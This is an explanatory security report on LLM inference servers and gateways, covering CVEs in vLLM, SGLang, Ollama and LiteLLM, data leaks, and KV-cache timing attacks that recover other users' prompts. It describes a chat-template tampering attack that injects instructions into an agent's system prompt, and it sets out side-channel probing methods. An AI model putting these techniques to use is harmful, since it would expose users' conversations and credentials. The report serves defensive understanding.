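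An attacker can also run code through a model's chat template, a short text that tells the server how to combine the system prompt, the user's question and earlier replies into a single sequence. Templates are written in Jinja2, a small language whose expressions the server evaluates, so a server that doesn't restrict them lets the model's publisher run Python code on it. CERT/CC (2026), a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported this weakness in SGLang's function for ranking documents (CVE-2026-5760). The cloud security company Wiz lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected (*CVE-2026-5760*). The Hacker News (2026) notes that llama_cpp_python, which runs models from Python, had a flaw of the same class in 2024 and vLLM had one in 2025. The remedy is a sandboxed version of the template engine, which already existed when SGLang's developers wrote the vulnerable function.

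### Messages between a server's own processes

The processes in an inference server exchange requests, tokens and settings. Many servers do this with ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs on one machine or across a network. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and rebuilds the object inside it with pickle, so a malicious message can run code just as a malicious model file can. If the connection runs over a network and the server does not check the sender, anyone who can reach the connection can run code on the machine without sending the model a prompt.

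In 2024, Oligo Security found this combination in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The Hacker News (2025) traces the pattern to the Llama Stack flaw and gives two severity scores for that flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

The evidence of copying is strongest for the later projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment that it was "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo first noticed the problem in Meta's code but does not trace a particular file from Meta to vLLM, so the two could have made the same mistake separately, since the convenient function was available to both.

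| Project | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default, May 2025 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message, May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format, in June 2025 |
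| SGLang | No CVE when Oligo published | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | No CVE when Oligo published | None |

The flaw in vLLM was harder to exploit than the general description of ShadowMQ suggests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) places it in the secondary machines of installations that spread one model over several hosts. These machines connect to a primary host and unpickle what it sends. An attacker would first have to take over the primary host, or redirect traffic on the local network so that a secondary machine connected to them instead. The clinic runs vLLM on one machine, so the flaw would not have affected it. In a larger hospital with a cluster, it would have let an attacker spread from one compromised machine to many.

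SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and in March 2026 Orca Security, another security company, described three more pickle flaws there. Two of them let an attacker without a login run code on a server that exposed certain optional features to the network, either the one that generates images and other media or the one that encodes inputs in separate processes. CERT/CC adds that the attacker would need to know which port the service was using. The third flaw was in a script that developers use to replay a crash, which would run code if someone gave it a malicious file.

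CERT/CC later published another flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-14890, in a backup system for models divided into specialised parts called experts. The system opened a ZeroMQ connection that other machines could reach and did not check who sent the messages. In CERT/CC's note on the flaw, Christopher Cullen wrote that SGLang's general setting for passing messages with pickle was still on by default. Each repair had fixed particular connections, but new features could still use pickle.

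### A video link that takes over the server

The attacks on internal connections need access to a port that the clinic can close, but another vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-22778, worked through the server's normal interface. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reproduces vLLM's advisory, which describes two faults that an attacker could combine.

The first fault leaked a memory address. When someone submitted an invalid image, vLLM returned the image library's error message, which included the address. Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses so that an attacker who corrupts some of it does not know where to send the program next. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the leak reduced the number of addresses to guess from 4 billion to about 8. Leaked memory can do harm without any code execution, as a flaw in the inference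 server Ollama showed, but here the leak made the second fault easier to exploit.

That fault was in the video decoder that vLLM uses. When decoding JPEG2000 images, it could write past the end of the memory set aside for them. An attacker who sent a link to a specially made video could overwrite neighbouring memory and, with the leaked address, make the server run commands. The server's security therefore depended on the video decoder, which few administrators would have considered part of the trusted computing base.

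The flaw received a severity score of 9.8. The software company Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical because the attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user. vLLM does not require a key by default, and setting one did not stop the attack, which also worked through an address that the key did not protect. Only servers running a video model on vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 are vulnerable, so the clinic's text model would not have been affected. If the clinic had let doctors submit ultrasound videos, its gateway could have blocked strangers, but anyone with a stolen staff login could have sent the link.

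### What systematic testing finds

Researchers made most of these discoveries by reading code and following a suspicion. Testing tools can search more widely. A fuzzer runs a program on many varied inputs and watches for failures. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer for inference servers. Its input is a timed series of requests, because some faults appear only when requests overlap. GRIEF changes when requests arrive, cancels some of them, and mixes in requests that share a prefix. When an answer looks wrong, it replays the requests under controlled conditions and discards cases where the model could plausibly have chosen either of two nearly equally likely tokens.

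Eight-hour runs on vLLM and SGLang with a small model revealed 15 potential vulnerabilities. The servers' developers confirmed 10, and two received CVE numbers. The paper's breakdown by type covers only 13, of which seven corrupted shared data, four slowed other users and two crashed or froze the server. Every request in these tests was valid on its own.

The data corruption faults are the most worrying for a clinic. In one, a request could reuse the wrong part of the KV cache and return a fluent answer with a wrong value, so a doctor could receive a wrong kidney result with no error message. The researchers tested the fault on maths problems with known solutions. Other users' harmless requests left the answers unchanged, but a request designed to trigger the fault altered some of them. Changing the text of the triggering request did not change the wrong answers, so an attacker could spoil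 another user's answer but not choose what it said.

In one of the slowdown faults, a single client sending one request at a time nearly stopped a vLLM server. Before the attack, half of the other users' requests received their first token within 12.1 milliseconds. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, and half of those waited more than 18 seconds. Service returned to normal once the attack ended. A crash in SGLang took about two minutes to find and ten seconds to reproduce.

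GRIEF found no remote code execution, but it did not test the places where the pickle flaws were. It sends valid requests through the documented interface, as an ordinary customer would, and does not send messages to internal ports, load hostile model files or submit malformed videos. Its results add integrity and availability faults to the known list, but they are not evidence that code execution is rare.

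Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, studied bugs of every kind, most of them unrelated to security. They randomly sampled closed bug reports up to December 2024 from five projects (llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM) and kept 929 after removing false reports. Crashes were the most common symptom (65%), followed by wrong output (13%). Crashes during installation or model conversion mostly inconvenience the person doing the work, but 363 of the 603 crashes occurred while the engine was starting up or serving requests. If outsiders can trigger one of those, they can use it to disrupt the service.

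The software is fragile partly because an engine has to support dozens of model families on many kinds of hardware, and each new model can need its own code. Of the causes Liu and colleagues identified, 41% were mistakes in the engines' own functions, 29% were problems with the environment, such as an incompatible GPU or library version, and 23% were configuration problems. Problems with parsing input and formatting output made up only 4%. That share is a poor measure of security, because an attacker needs only one such mistake, and researchers usually report serious ones privately instead of posting them on a public bug tracker.

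### Why the same flaws return

Oligo blames the pace of development. Open-source projects compete on speed, and borrowing a rival's fast design is easier than developing one independently. Developers who copy a file also copy its unsafe parts, and the documentation for the convenient functions seldom warns of the danger. Oligo adds that code-writing assistants tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

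Another cause is the assumption that only trusted processes can send messages to the server. Pickle is a reasonable way to exchange objects between two processes of the same program on the same machine, since an attacker who can tamper with those messages can usually control the program anyway. The assumption fails when developers spread the work over several machines and keep passing messages the same way, because the messages then cross a trust boundary that the design didn't account for. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of them clearly part of working inference servers.

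Meta and Modular replaced pickle with data-only formats, so a malicious message can no longer make the receiver call a function. Nvidia's fix for TensorRT-LLM is weaker. It keeps pickle but adds an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret key, so the receiver can reject messages from anyone without the key. But an attacker who takes over one machine in the cluster also obtains the key and can run code on the rest.

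A repair can also fail because new code bypasses it. vLLM's developers had built a component, a kind of reference monitor, that checks links and file paths before the server fetches an image, and they had strengthened it in response to three advisories. But nothing forced new code to use the component, and the developers later added support for a model whose code fetched images and audio directly. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists the result as a flaw of the same class, which let a user make the server read local files or contact addresses that the user could not reach.

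The fix to Transformers makes the library ignore two named internal fields in a downloaded configuration, which blocks the known attack but leaves other internal fields open. Pluto would prefer a list of permitted fields, so that the library would ignore any field its developers overlooked. A second, stronger change makes the library refuse to download attention code from outside an official Hugging Face collection unless the user has switched on trust_remote_code, regardless of how it received the repository's name.

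Pluto's broader advice is to assume that loading any model may run code, and to load models where that code can do little damage. The clinic can download a model on a separate machine that holds no passwords or patient records, check it there, and copy it to the GPU server. If the GPU server cannot open connections to the internet, the attack on Transformers fails when the library tries to fetch the attacker's package. A pickle file contains its own code, which would still run, so the clinic should keep its rule against that format. This setup makes every new model and software update, including security fixes, slower to install.

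## Conversations and credentials exposed by ordinary software faults

An attacker who can run a program on a server can read whatever passes through it, but conversations and keys often leak without such access. A server may send out part of its memory, give one user another user's record, or keep its logs in a database with no password. These faults expose the data itself, so nobody has to infer it from timing or size.

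### A model file that declares more data than it holds

Suppose one department at the clinic sets up its own assistant with Ollama, a popular open-source server for running models on one's own machines. Before version 0.17.1, anyone who could reach an Ollama server over the network could copy parts of its memory. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from Cyera, the security company that found the flaw (CVE-2026-7482, severity 9.1), explains how.

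Ollama reads models from GGUF files, which contain a model's weights and state the size of each array of weights. When someone creates a model from an uploaded file, Ollama can convert the weights to a less precise number format to save memory, a step called quantization. The faulty code loaded the weights into a buffer, a stretch of memory set aside for them, and then processed as many weights as the file declared. If a file held 1,000 weights of 2 bytes each but declared a million, Ollama would process the 1,000 weights and then about 2 MB of the memory after them. According to The Hacker News, the programming language normally prevents such reads, but this code used a feature that bypasses the protection.

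The neighbouring memory could contain other users' prompts, the system prompts of running models, and environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts and often include API keys. Ollama wrote all this into the new model file as if it were weights. The attacker could then use Ollama's ordinary model-publishing function to send the file to their own server. The whole attack took three requests, none of which needed a password. Cyera warns that the damage is greater where engineers have connected Ollama to a coding agent, because the files and tool results the agent reads also pass through the server's memory.

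Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers that could be reached from the public internet, some of which may already have had the fix. Ollama has no login of its own. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* and *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026), a later report on Cyera's own website, both say that a default installation accepts connections only from its own machine. Cyera's advisory says that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default, which seems to be wrong. Most of the 300,000 servers were therefore probably open because someone, or some other program, had changed the setting.

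The fix makes Ollama compare the declared size with the size of the buffer before converting. Borecraft reports in a guide to the flaw that Ollama released the fix on February 25, 2026 without marking it as a security update, and that the flaw had no CVE number until April 28. As with the Transformers flaw, administrators had little reason to update quickly before then. Borecraft also notes that CERT/CC published a separate report of a similar flaw in the same conversion code on April 22. It is not publicly known whether version 0.17.1 fixes that flaw too.

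The bounds check removes the fault, but two other controls would have prevented the theft even if nobody had known about the fault. Requiring a login for Ollama would have kept out strangers, though not staff. A firewall rule blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the finished file from leaving the clinic.

### A reply meant for someone else

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI traced the problem to a library for connecting to Redis, a fast data store. The company kept copies of account information in Redis so that its servers did not have to query the main database for every request.

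The servers shared a pool of connections to Redis, and each connection worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for answers. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the queue, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type of data and the user saw an error. Sometimes it was the right type, and the server displayed another person's information without an error. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI had made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made the fault far more likely.

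Besides the titles, the first message of a new conversation may have appeared in someone else's history. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, e-mail and postal addresses, and the last four digits and expiry date of a credit card, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else, because another subscriber would have seen them only by opening a particular account page or a misdirected e-mail. It could not rule out earlier cases.

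ChatGPT did not check that the data it returned belonged to the person asking for it. No attack was involved, and stronger passwords would not have helped because every user had logged in properly. OpenAI added the check after the library's developers had fixed the queues. At the clinic, the gateway might keep a copy of each doctor's recent conversations. If every copy includes the doctor's identity, and the gateway checks it against the current session before displaying anything, a mix-up of this kind produces an error message instead of disclosing a letter.

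### Logs that anyone could open

Operators log requests to trace faults, bill customers and detect abuse. A log that includes the full text of each request contains a copy of every conversation, and it is often stored in a system that is less well protected than the service itself.

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz examined the internet-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model had just made it famous. Within minutes they found a database that accepted commands from anyone, with no password. One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and API keys. Outsiders had full control over the database's contents, and Wiz thought some configurations would also have let them read files on the server. The researchers did not test this because they limited themselves to listing what was there.

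Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed the database promptly. It is unknown how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it. The oldest entries dated from January 6, and Fortune (2025) reported the discovery on January 31, so the million entries had built up in less than four weeks. Either a password or a firewall that kept the database off the public internet would have stopped the leak.

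Short retention still limits the damage after those two controls have failed. If the clinic's doctors ask 300 questions a day and the gateway keeps the full text for a year, an intruder finds about 110,000 questions with the attached patient letters. With a limit of seven days, the intruder finds 2,100. The limit doesn't protect questions that arrive while the intruder still has access, and it can make it harder for an operator to work out whom a fault has harmed. OpenAI used its logs and other records to identify the subscribers it had to notify. The clinic can reduce this problem by deleting the text of conversations after a few days and keeping a longer record of who made each request, when, and which patient's file it touched. It should also remove keys and passwords from log entries before storing them, since a stolen key works until somebody cancels it.

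Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes an online storage folder that 302.ai, which resells access to many companies' models, had left open to the public. The folder held 17.6 million files, totaling 22.72 terabytes. Most of the volume was images, video and audio, but there were also over 144,000 chat logs and 26,000 archives of conversation data, some with birth dates and home addresses that users had typed in. Cybernews found the folder on August 2, 2026, notified 302.ai on August 11, and saw on September 8 that it was closed. Its researchers had no evidence that criminals had copied anything. Some of the logs came from a customer-support chatbot that a manufacturer ran through 302.ai, and the people who used it had probably never heard of 302.ai.

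A phone app called Chat & Ask AI, which passes questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a related mistake. Its database required users to authenticate, but the configuration let outsiders easily gain authenticated access. According to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*, a researcher could reach some 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and checked a sample of over a million to confirm the exposure. The model companies had no part in either failure. The intermediary had stored the conversations, so a customer who read only the model company's privacy terms would not have learned how the intermediary handled them.

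### A gateway that holds every key

Organisations that use several companies' models often put a gateway in front of them. Applications send all requests to the gateway in one format, and the gateway adds the right company's API key to each request and forwards it. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway with 97 million downloads a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. Other products include it, so an organisation may be running it without having chosen to.

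A gateway helps security because applications no longer need to hold a model company's key, and administrators can limit spending or withdraw someone's access in one place. But suppose the clinic had twenty applications that used three model companies. Someone who broke into one application could read its conversations and steal any keys it held, while someone who broke into the gateway would get the keys to all three companies and the conversations of all twenty applications. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the intruder could also forge the models' replies, which is worse than reading them if an agent acts on them.

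Check Point, a security company, published details of two LiteLLM flaws on October 13, 2026. In the first, CVE-2026-35029 (severity 8.7), the function that changes the gateway's settings checked that the caller had logged in but not that the caller was an administrator. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), any logged-in user could replace an administrator's name and password, or make the gateway run Python code of the user's choosing. A user could also read a file on the server by setting it as the logo, which made the gateway return its contents. OSV gives no configuration change that blocks the attack and advises giving out fewer keys until the update is installed.

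The second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, was a server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker has chosen. The request has the server's access, which may include machines that accept connections only from inside the organisation, and it may carry the server's credentials. LiteLLM let any user choose where the gateway sent a request for a model. If the user named their own machine, the gateway sent the model company's API key there with the request. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives this flaw a severity of 5.3, which seems low for a clinic whose gateway holds valuable keys.

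Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* reports that the first flaw was fixed in version 1.83.0 and the second in version 1.83.9, released on April 17, 2026. Users therefore had about six months to update before Check Point explained the flaws publicly. Updating does not invalidate stolen keys, so an organisation that suspects an intrusion also has to cancel its keys and issue new ones.

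LiteLLM has had repeated SSRF vulnerabilities. The developers fixed an earlier one, CVE-2024-6587, by rejecting any request that named a destination address, but the check examined only the outermost level of the request and missed an address placed one level deeper. Attackers then tried to exploit this gap. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports 2,721 hostile requests to decoy gateways from 21 addresses between April 7 and June 1, 2026. Of these, 2,704 were attempts to make a connection-testing function send out the master key, the credential that controls the gateway. The requests all appeared to come from one automated tool, and they were attempts on decoys, not successful thefts. On real gateways running affected versions, the attack worked if the administrator had set no master key or had kept the example key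 from the documentation. SentinelOne describes another flaw of this type, CVE-2026-84377, which became public in September 2026.

Checking the wording of each request is difficult partly because a gateway has to send requests to outside addresses with keys attached, so the check must anticipate every place where an address can appear. A firewall that lets the gateway contact only the clinic's chosen model companies works regardless of the request's contents. The gateway could also tie each key to one destination, so that it never sends a company's key to any other address.

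Criminals have exploited other LiteLLM flaws. In June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed attacks through CVE-2026-42271, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). Two functions for testing a connection to a tool would run any command included in the request, and any user's key was enough to call them. In March, a criminal group also published two altered versions of LiteLLM containing code that steals credentials, which Clubic says were available for about 40 minutes. Check Point seems right to advise including gateways in ordinary security tests, and in particular logging in as a user with few permissions and trying the administrators' functions.

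### A local server that a web page could reach

Running a model locally keeps conversations away from model companies and gateways, but the local server can itself be exposed to the network. NemoClaw, which Nvidia released in March 2026, runs an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox and can use Ollama on the same computer to run the model. Programs inside the sandbox cannot reach an Ollama server that accepts connections only from its own machine, so NemoClaw configured Ollama to accept connections on every network interface. The installer still displayed Ollama's location as "localhost", the name for the computer itself.

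Itach and Luz, of Oasis Security, found that this setting opened the server to any website the user visited (CVE-2026-65105). Browsers normally let a web page's scripts read data only from the site that supplied the page, and they identify a site by its name. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker owns the site's name and, after the page has loaded, changes the records that translate it into a network address so that it points to the visitor's own computer. Because the name is the same, the browser lets the scripts communicate with Ollama.

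Ollama already had a defence against DNS rebinding. Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, had reported the vulnerability for the security consultancy NCC Group, and version 0.1.29 fixed it. Current versions reject requests addressed to an unfamiliar name, but they skip this check when Ollama listens on every network interface, as NemoClaw had configured it to do. Because the server also required no login, the web page had full use of it, as did every other device on the local network.

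The web page could read the names of the installed models, their system prompts and the computer's name. Itach and Luz do not list past conversations among the exposed data, but an attacker could get at future ones by changing the model. Itach and Luz altered the model's chat template so that it added their instruction to every system prompt. The addition was invisible to the agent's software and remained after the web page was closed. An agent with internet access might then follow an instruction to send its conversations elsewhere. The sandbox limits what such an agent can do to the computer, but not what it can do with any company code and internal services it has permission to use.

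Aviatrix, a network security company, reports that NemoClaw 0.0.35 fixes the problem on macOS and Linux, while Windows users get only a warning. Either a login on Ollama or a connection that only the sandbox could use would have blocked access from both the web page and the neighbouring devices.

### What the customer still has to trust the provider with

Someone other than the customer operates most of these controls. If the clinic replaced its own server with a model company's service, encryption would protect the letters only until they arrived, because the company's servers have to decrypt a prompt to process it. The clinic could not see whether the company checked the owner of each cached record or put a password on its log database. A company can agree by contract to delete data after 30 days, but the customer cannot observe the deletion. Deleting a letter from the logs also would not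 remove it from a model that had already memorised it in training.

Customers also depend on the provider to tell them when something has gone wrong. OpenAI published a detailed account and wrote to the subscribers it had identified. 302.ai had not answered Cybernews' questions when the article appeared.

If the clinic hosts its own model, it takes over most of these duties and may perform them worse than a large company would. It still relies on the cloud company that owns the machine, unless the hardware blocks the owner's access. Under either arrangement, the clinic can send less information. It can replace patients' names with codes before a letter leaves its systems and verify this itself, though a rare diagnosis combined with a date of birth may still identify the patient.

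## What a shared cache reveals about other users' prompts

Even if a clinic required logins, installed every update and secured its logs, one doctor could still learn what another had asked by timing the assistant's replies. Timing is a side channel, so the attack doesn't depend on what the replies say. An eavesdropper on the network can also learn something from timing, but a user with an account can learn more because they choose which questions to time.

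### How the server recognises repeated text

The KV cache stores the results of prefill so that a later prompt with the same beginning can reuse them. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) explains that vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and gives each block a label. The label is a hash, a short code that practically never repeats for a different input. vLLM computes it from the block's own tokens and the previous block's label, so two blocks share a label only if their prompts match from the first token through the end of the block.

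When a prompt arrives, the server looks up its labels in order, reuses the stored results until a label doesn't match, and computes the rest. Blocks stay in memory after the reply ends, until the server needs the space. Commercial providers say they keep blocks for five minutes to 24 hours.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia L40S GPU, prefill took 68 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096. When those tokens are already in the cache (a hit), the server skips this work and returns the first token that much sooner than after a miss. A fast reply to text the sender has never used before therefore means that someone else has used it.

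### Testing fifty diagnoses

Suppose the clinic's assistant has a form for treatment questions. Each prompt from the form contains the standing instructions, the patient's name, one of 50 diagnoses from a menu, and then a page of standard questions. A colleague in another department who knows the form and the patient's name could learn the diagnosis by sending at most 50 prompts, one for each diagnosis, and noting which one gets a fast reply.

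The page of standard questions makes the difference in reply time easier to detect. A wrong guess at the diagnosis changes the label of its own block and, because the labels form a chain, the labels of all the blocks after it. The server then has to process the whole page again, so a secret of one or two words can change the reply time by as much as a page of text does.

If the doctor had typed the question freely, the colleague would have to guess all 16 tokens of a block before seeing any speedup. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^72 different blocks. Even if only 50 tokens were plausible at each position, there would be more than 10^27 possible blocks. Not knowing part of the form also multiplies the number of prompts needed. If the form could be about any of 2,000 patients, the colleague would need up to 100,000 prompts instead of 50.

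Testing a diagnosis also puts it in the cache, so a second test would be fast whether or not anyone else had sent it. The colleague therefore gets only one informative test of each diagnosis until the server discards the text. A cache hit shows only that someone sent the text recently, not who sent it.

On each try, the attacker tests whether the cache holds one particular text, which researchers call testing for membership. They score the attacker by advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the cache holds the text minus the probability of answering "cached" when it does not. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect test gives 1.

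Sun and Xiao prove that limiting this advantage also limits how well an attacker can guess among several candidates. Suppose the candidates have equal length and differ in only one stretch of blocks, and the server reads text only to look it up in the cache. If the advantage is at most ε and the attacker's best guess beforehand is right with probability p, the attacker's guess after the attack is right with probability at most p + (1 − p) × 2ε. With 50 equally likely diagnoses and ε = 1%, the chance rises from 2% to no more than 4%. Limiting guessing does not always limit the advantage, because an attacker who can test a given text cannot necessarily reconstruct an unknown one.

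### Attacks that rebuild a prompt

Some attacks reconstruct prompts. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) recovered system prompts one token at a time, which is possible on a server that can match single tokens rather than only whole blocks. They trained a classifier on reply times measured in advance to detect cache hits, then tried likely next tokens and kept the one that produced a hit. They sent batches of unrelated requests to push their own guesses out of the cache. The attack recovered tokens with 89.0% accuracy, using an average of about 111 queries per token.

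PromptPeek, an attack that Wu and others presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, infers other users' prompts from the order of replies. SGLang can serve the request with the longest cached match first, so an attacker who sends many guesses together can see which one is answered first. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists PromptPeek's reported success rates as 99% for a user's input, 98% for a template and 95% for a whole prompt, at 148 to 306 requests per token.

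The InputSnatch attack comes closest to the case of the clinic's form. On vLLM it recovers blocks of 16 tokens, and according to Song and colleagues it works only if the attacker already knows the fixed parts of the prompt. In a medical test, it reportedly recovered 62% of the targets exactly.

Guessing is easier when a language model proposes the candidates. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) hid the personal details in four collections of prompts and asked a small model to fill them in. It succeeded for 23% to 53% of the prompts that had such details. These figures probably overstate how easy it is to guess a patient's record, because the software they used also counted public facts, such as a politician's visit to Berlin, as personal information.

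Researchers ran these attacks mostly under laboratory conditions. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, note that Song and colleagues had no network delays and knew what kind of prompts to expect. Gu and colleagues could not extract prompts from real services because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess.

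### What commercial services shared

Gu and colleagues showed that many services shared their caches between customers. In September and October 2024, they tested 17 providers using two accounts. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the other sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. They repeated this 250 times and compared the reply times with those for entirely new random prompts. Without caching, both sets of times would follow the same distribution. They reported caching only if the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed arising by chance was below 10^-8.

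"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" used reply times to detect caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared the cache across unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the 7, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. Its GPT-4o mini chat model shared the cache only within an organisation, as the company's documentation said. The total of 8 is a minimum, because DeepSeek also had a cache and reported hits in its usage figures, but its reply times did not show them.

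The audit also found that OpenAI's embedding model reused cached results between prompts with the same beginning and different endings. This is possible only if the model processes each token without using later ones, so the cache hits revealed its general architecture, which OpenAI had not published.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five then made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. By late 2026, according to Sun and Xiao, commercial APIs limited each cache to an organisation, a workspace or an account. Fireworks, one of the seven providers in the audit, now gives timing attacks as the reason for the limit.

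Many people can still share one account. If the clinic sent all its doctors' questions to a model company through a gateway with one API key, the company would treat the doctors as a single customer and let them share a cache. Resellers that merge their clients' identities create the same problem on a larger scale. Sun and Xiao have observed some that do this, and they cite *CacheProbe* (2026), an audit of gateways, as reporting the same.

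### The saved time reaches other requests

Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that a provider cannot hide cache hits by delaying each reply until a miss would have finished, because the requests waiting behind a hit are still processed sooner. Gu and colleagues had suggested this defence, which would let the provider keep the shared cache and save GPU time, although users would lose the faster replies.

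An inference server processes a limited number of tokens in each step (2,048 for vLLM's default settings on an L40S). It takes requests in order of arrival and starts a new step as soon as the last one ends. When a cache hit reduces the tokens a request needs by 1,024, every request behind it moves up by the full 1,024 tokens. In one test, 16 requests were waiting behind such a hit, and each finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

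An attacker can send a candidate text, the probe, along with unrelated requests that Sun and Xiao call listeners. Listeners that arrive after the probe finish sooner if the cache held the candidate, no matter how long the server delays its reply to the probe.

Because the server processes work in whole steps, even a small cache hit can have a large effect on reply times. Suppose the probe and the listener behind it exactly fill a step when one 16-token block is cached. If that block is not cached, the listener's last 16 tokens move to the next step, and its reply arrives about 156 milliseconds later. On an idle server, the probe's own reply time gave an advantage of 0.07 for a 16-token hit, while the listeners' reply times gave 0.987.

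On a busy server, other people's requests change what each step contains, so the attacker puts listeners on both sides of the probe. Listeners that finish in the same step get their replies together, which lets the attacker count the steps between the two groups. Sun and Xiao tested this on one vLLM server by replaying a public record of traffic to a Microsoft Azure service. With the server at up to half its capacity, a single probe detected texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98.

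At those loads, the attack gave one false positive in 782 trials where the text was not in the cache. A positive is still less reliable when few candidates are likely to be in the cache. Using a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, Sun and Xiao calculate that a positive is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, and at least 14% of the time if one in 1,000 is. The clinic's menu of 50 is well within the useful range.

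A shared cache can also reveal which documents a system retrieved for another user. In another test, a victim asked questions through LlamaIndex, which fetched passages from 48 Wikipedia articles. An attacker who knew when the victim asked tried to identify which of four passages the system had fetched first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance. At the clinic, an attacker who knew which treatment guideline the assistant fetched might be able to infer the question.

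### What the attack needs

The attacker must know the whole candidate text, and the victim must have sent it recently enough that the server still has it cached. No other request should arrive while the probe and its listeners are arriving. The server must also process requests in the order they arrive and have spare memory and capacity.

An attacker who sends all the test requests in one short burst is unlikely to be interrupted by other users' requests. If those arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, the chance that none arrives in a window of w seconds is e^(−λw). Testing for a 1,024-token text took 51 requests in a window of about a tenth of a second. With 2.27 other requests per second, roughly half the server's capacity, no other request arrived in the window about 80% of the time, and most interruptions did not ruin the measurement. A burst of that size may exceed one account's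 rate limit, but the attacker can spread it over several accounts.

The listeners need a longer text when each step can process more tokens. On a newer GPU with a default limit of 8,192 tokens per step, the advantage for a 1,024-token text fell to between 0.14 and 0.45. Spreading requests across several servers also makes the attack harder if the router ignores which server holds the text, because the probe may go to the wrong one. However, honest users' requests then miss the cache just as often. Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial service, so the limits and routing rules an attacker would face there are unknown. Their attack can only check for a text the attacker already knows and cannot reconstruct a prompt.

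### Blurring the signal with delays

A server could add a random delay to every reply. The difficulty is that each listener carries the same shift, so an attacker who averages several of them cancels most of the noise. Suppose there are k listeners on each side of the probe, a hit shifts the later group by s, and the delays have standard deviation σ. If the server's own timing is steady, the advantage is at least

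2Φ( s / (2√(2σ²/k)) ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. KVGov, a proposed defence, adds delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. For a 1,024-token hit, s is 69 milliseconds, and with eight listeners on each side the formula gives an advantage above 0.99. In Sun and Xiao's measurements it was 0.986 to 0.989 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more. To bring the bound down to 0.1, σ would have to be about 550 milliseconds.

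Exponentially distributed delays, which are usually short and occasionally very long, had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, or 9 to 16 times the shift, to cut the advantage to 0.1. A cache hit on 1,024 tokens saves 0.07 seconds, so the clinic's doctors would get faster replies without a cache.

### Whether a busy server hides the signal

In September 2026, Abu Bakar reported in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* that timing becomes unreliable once several people use a server. Abu Bakar timed prompts before and after they entered the cache of a live vLLM server that was also answering real users, then added artificial traffic.

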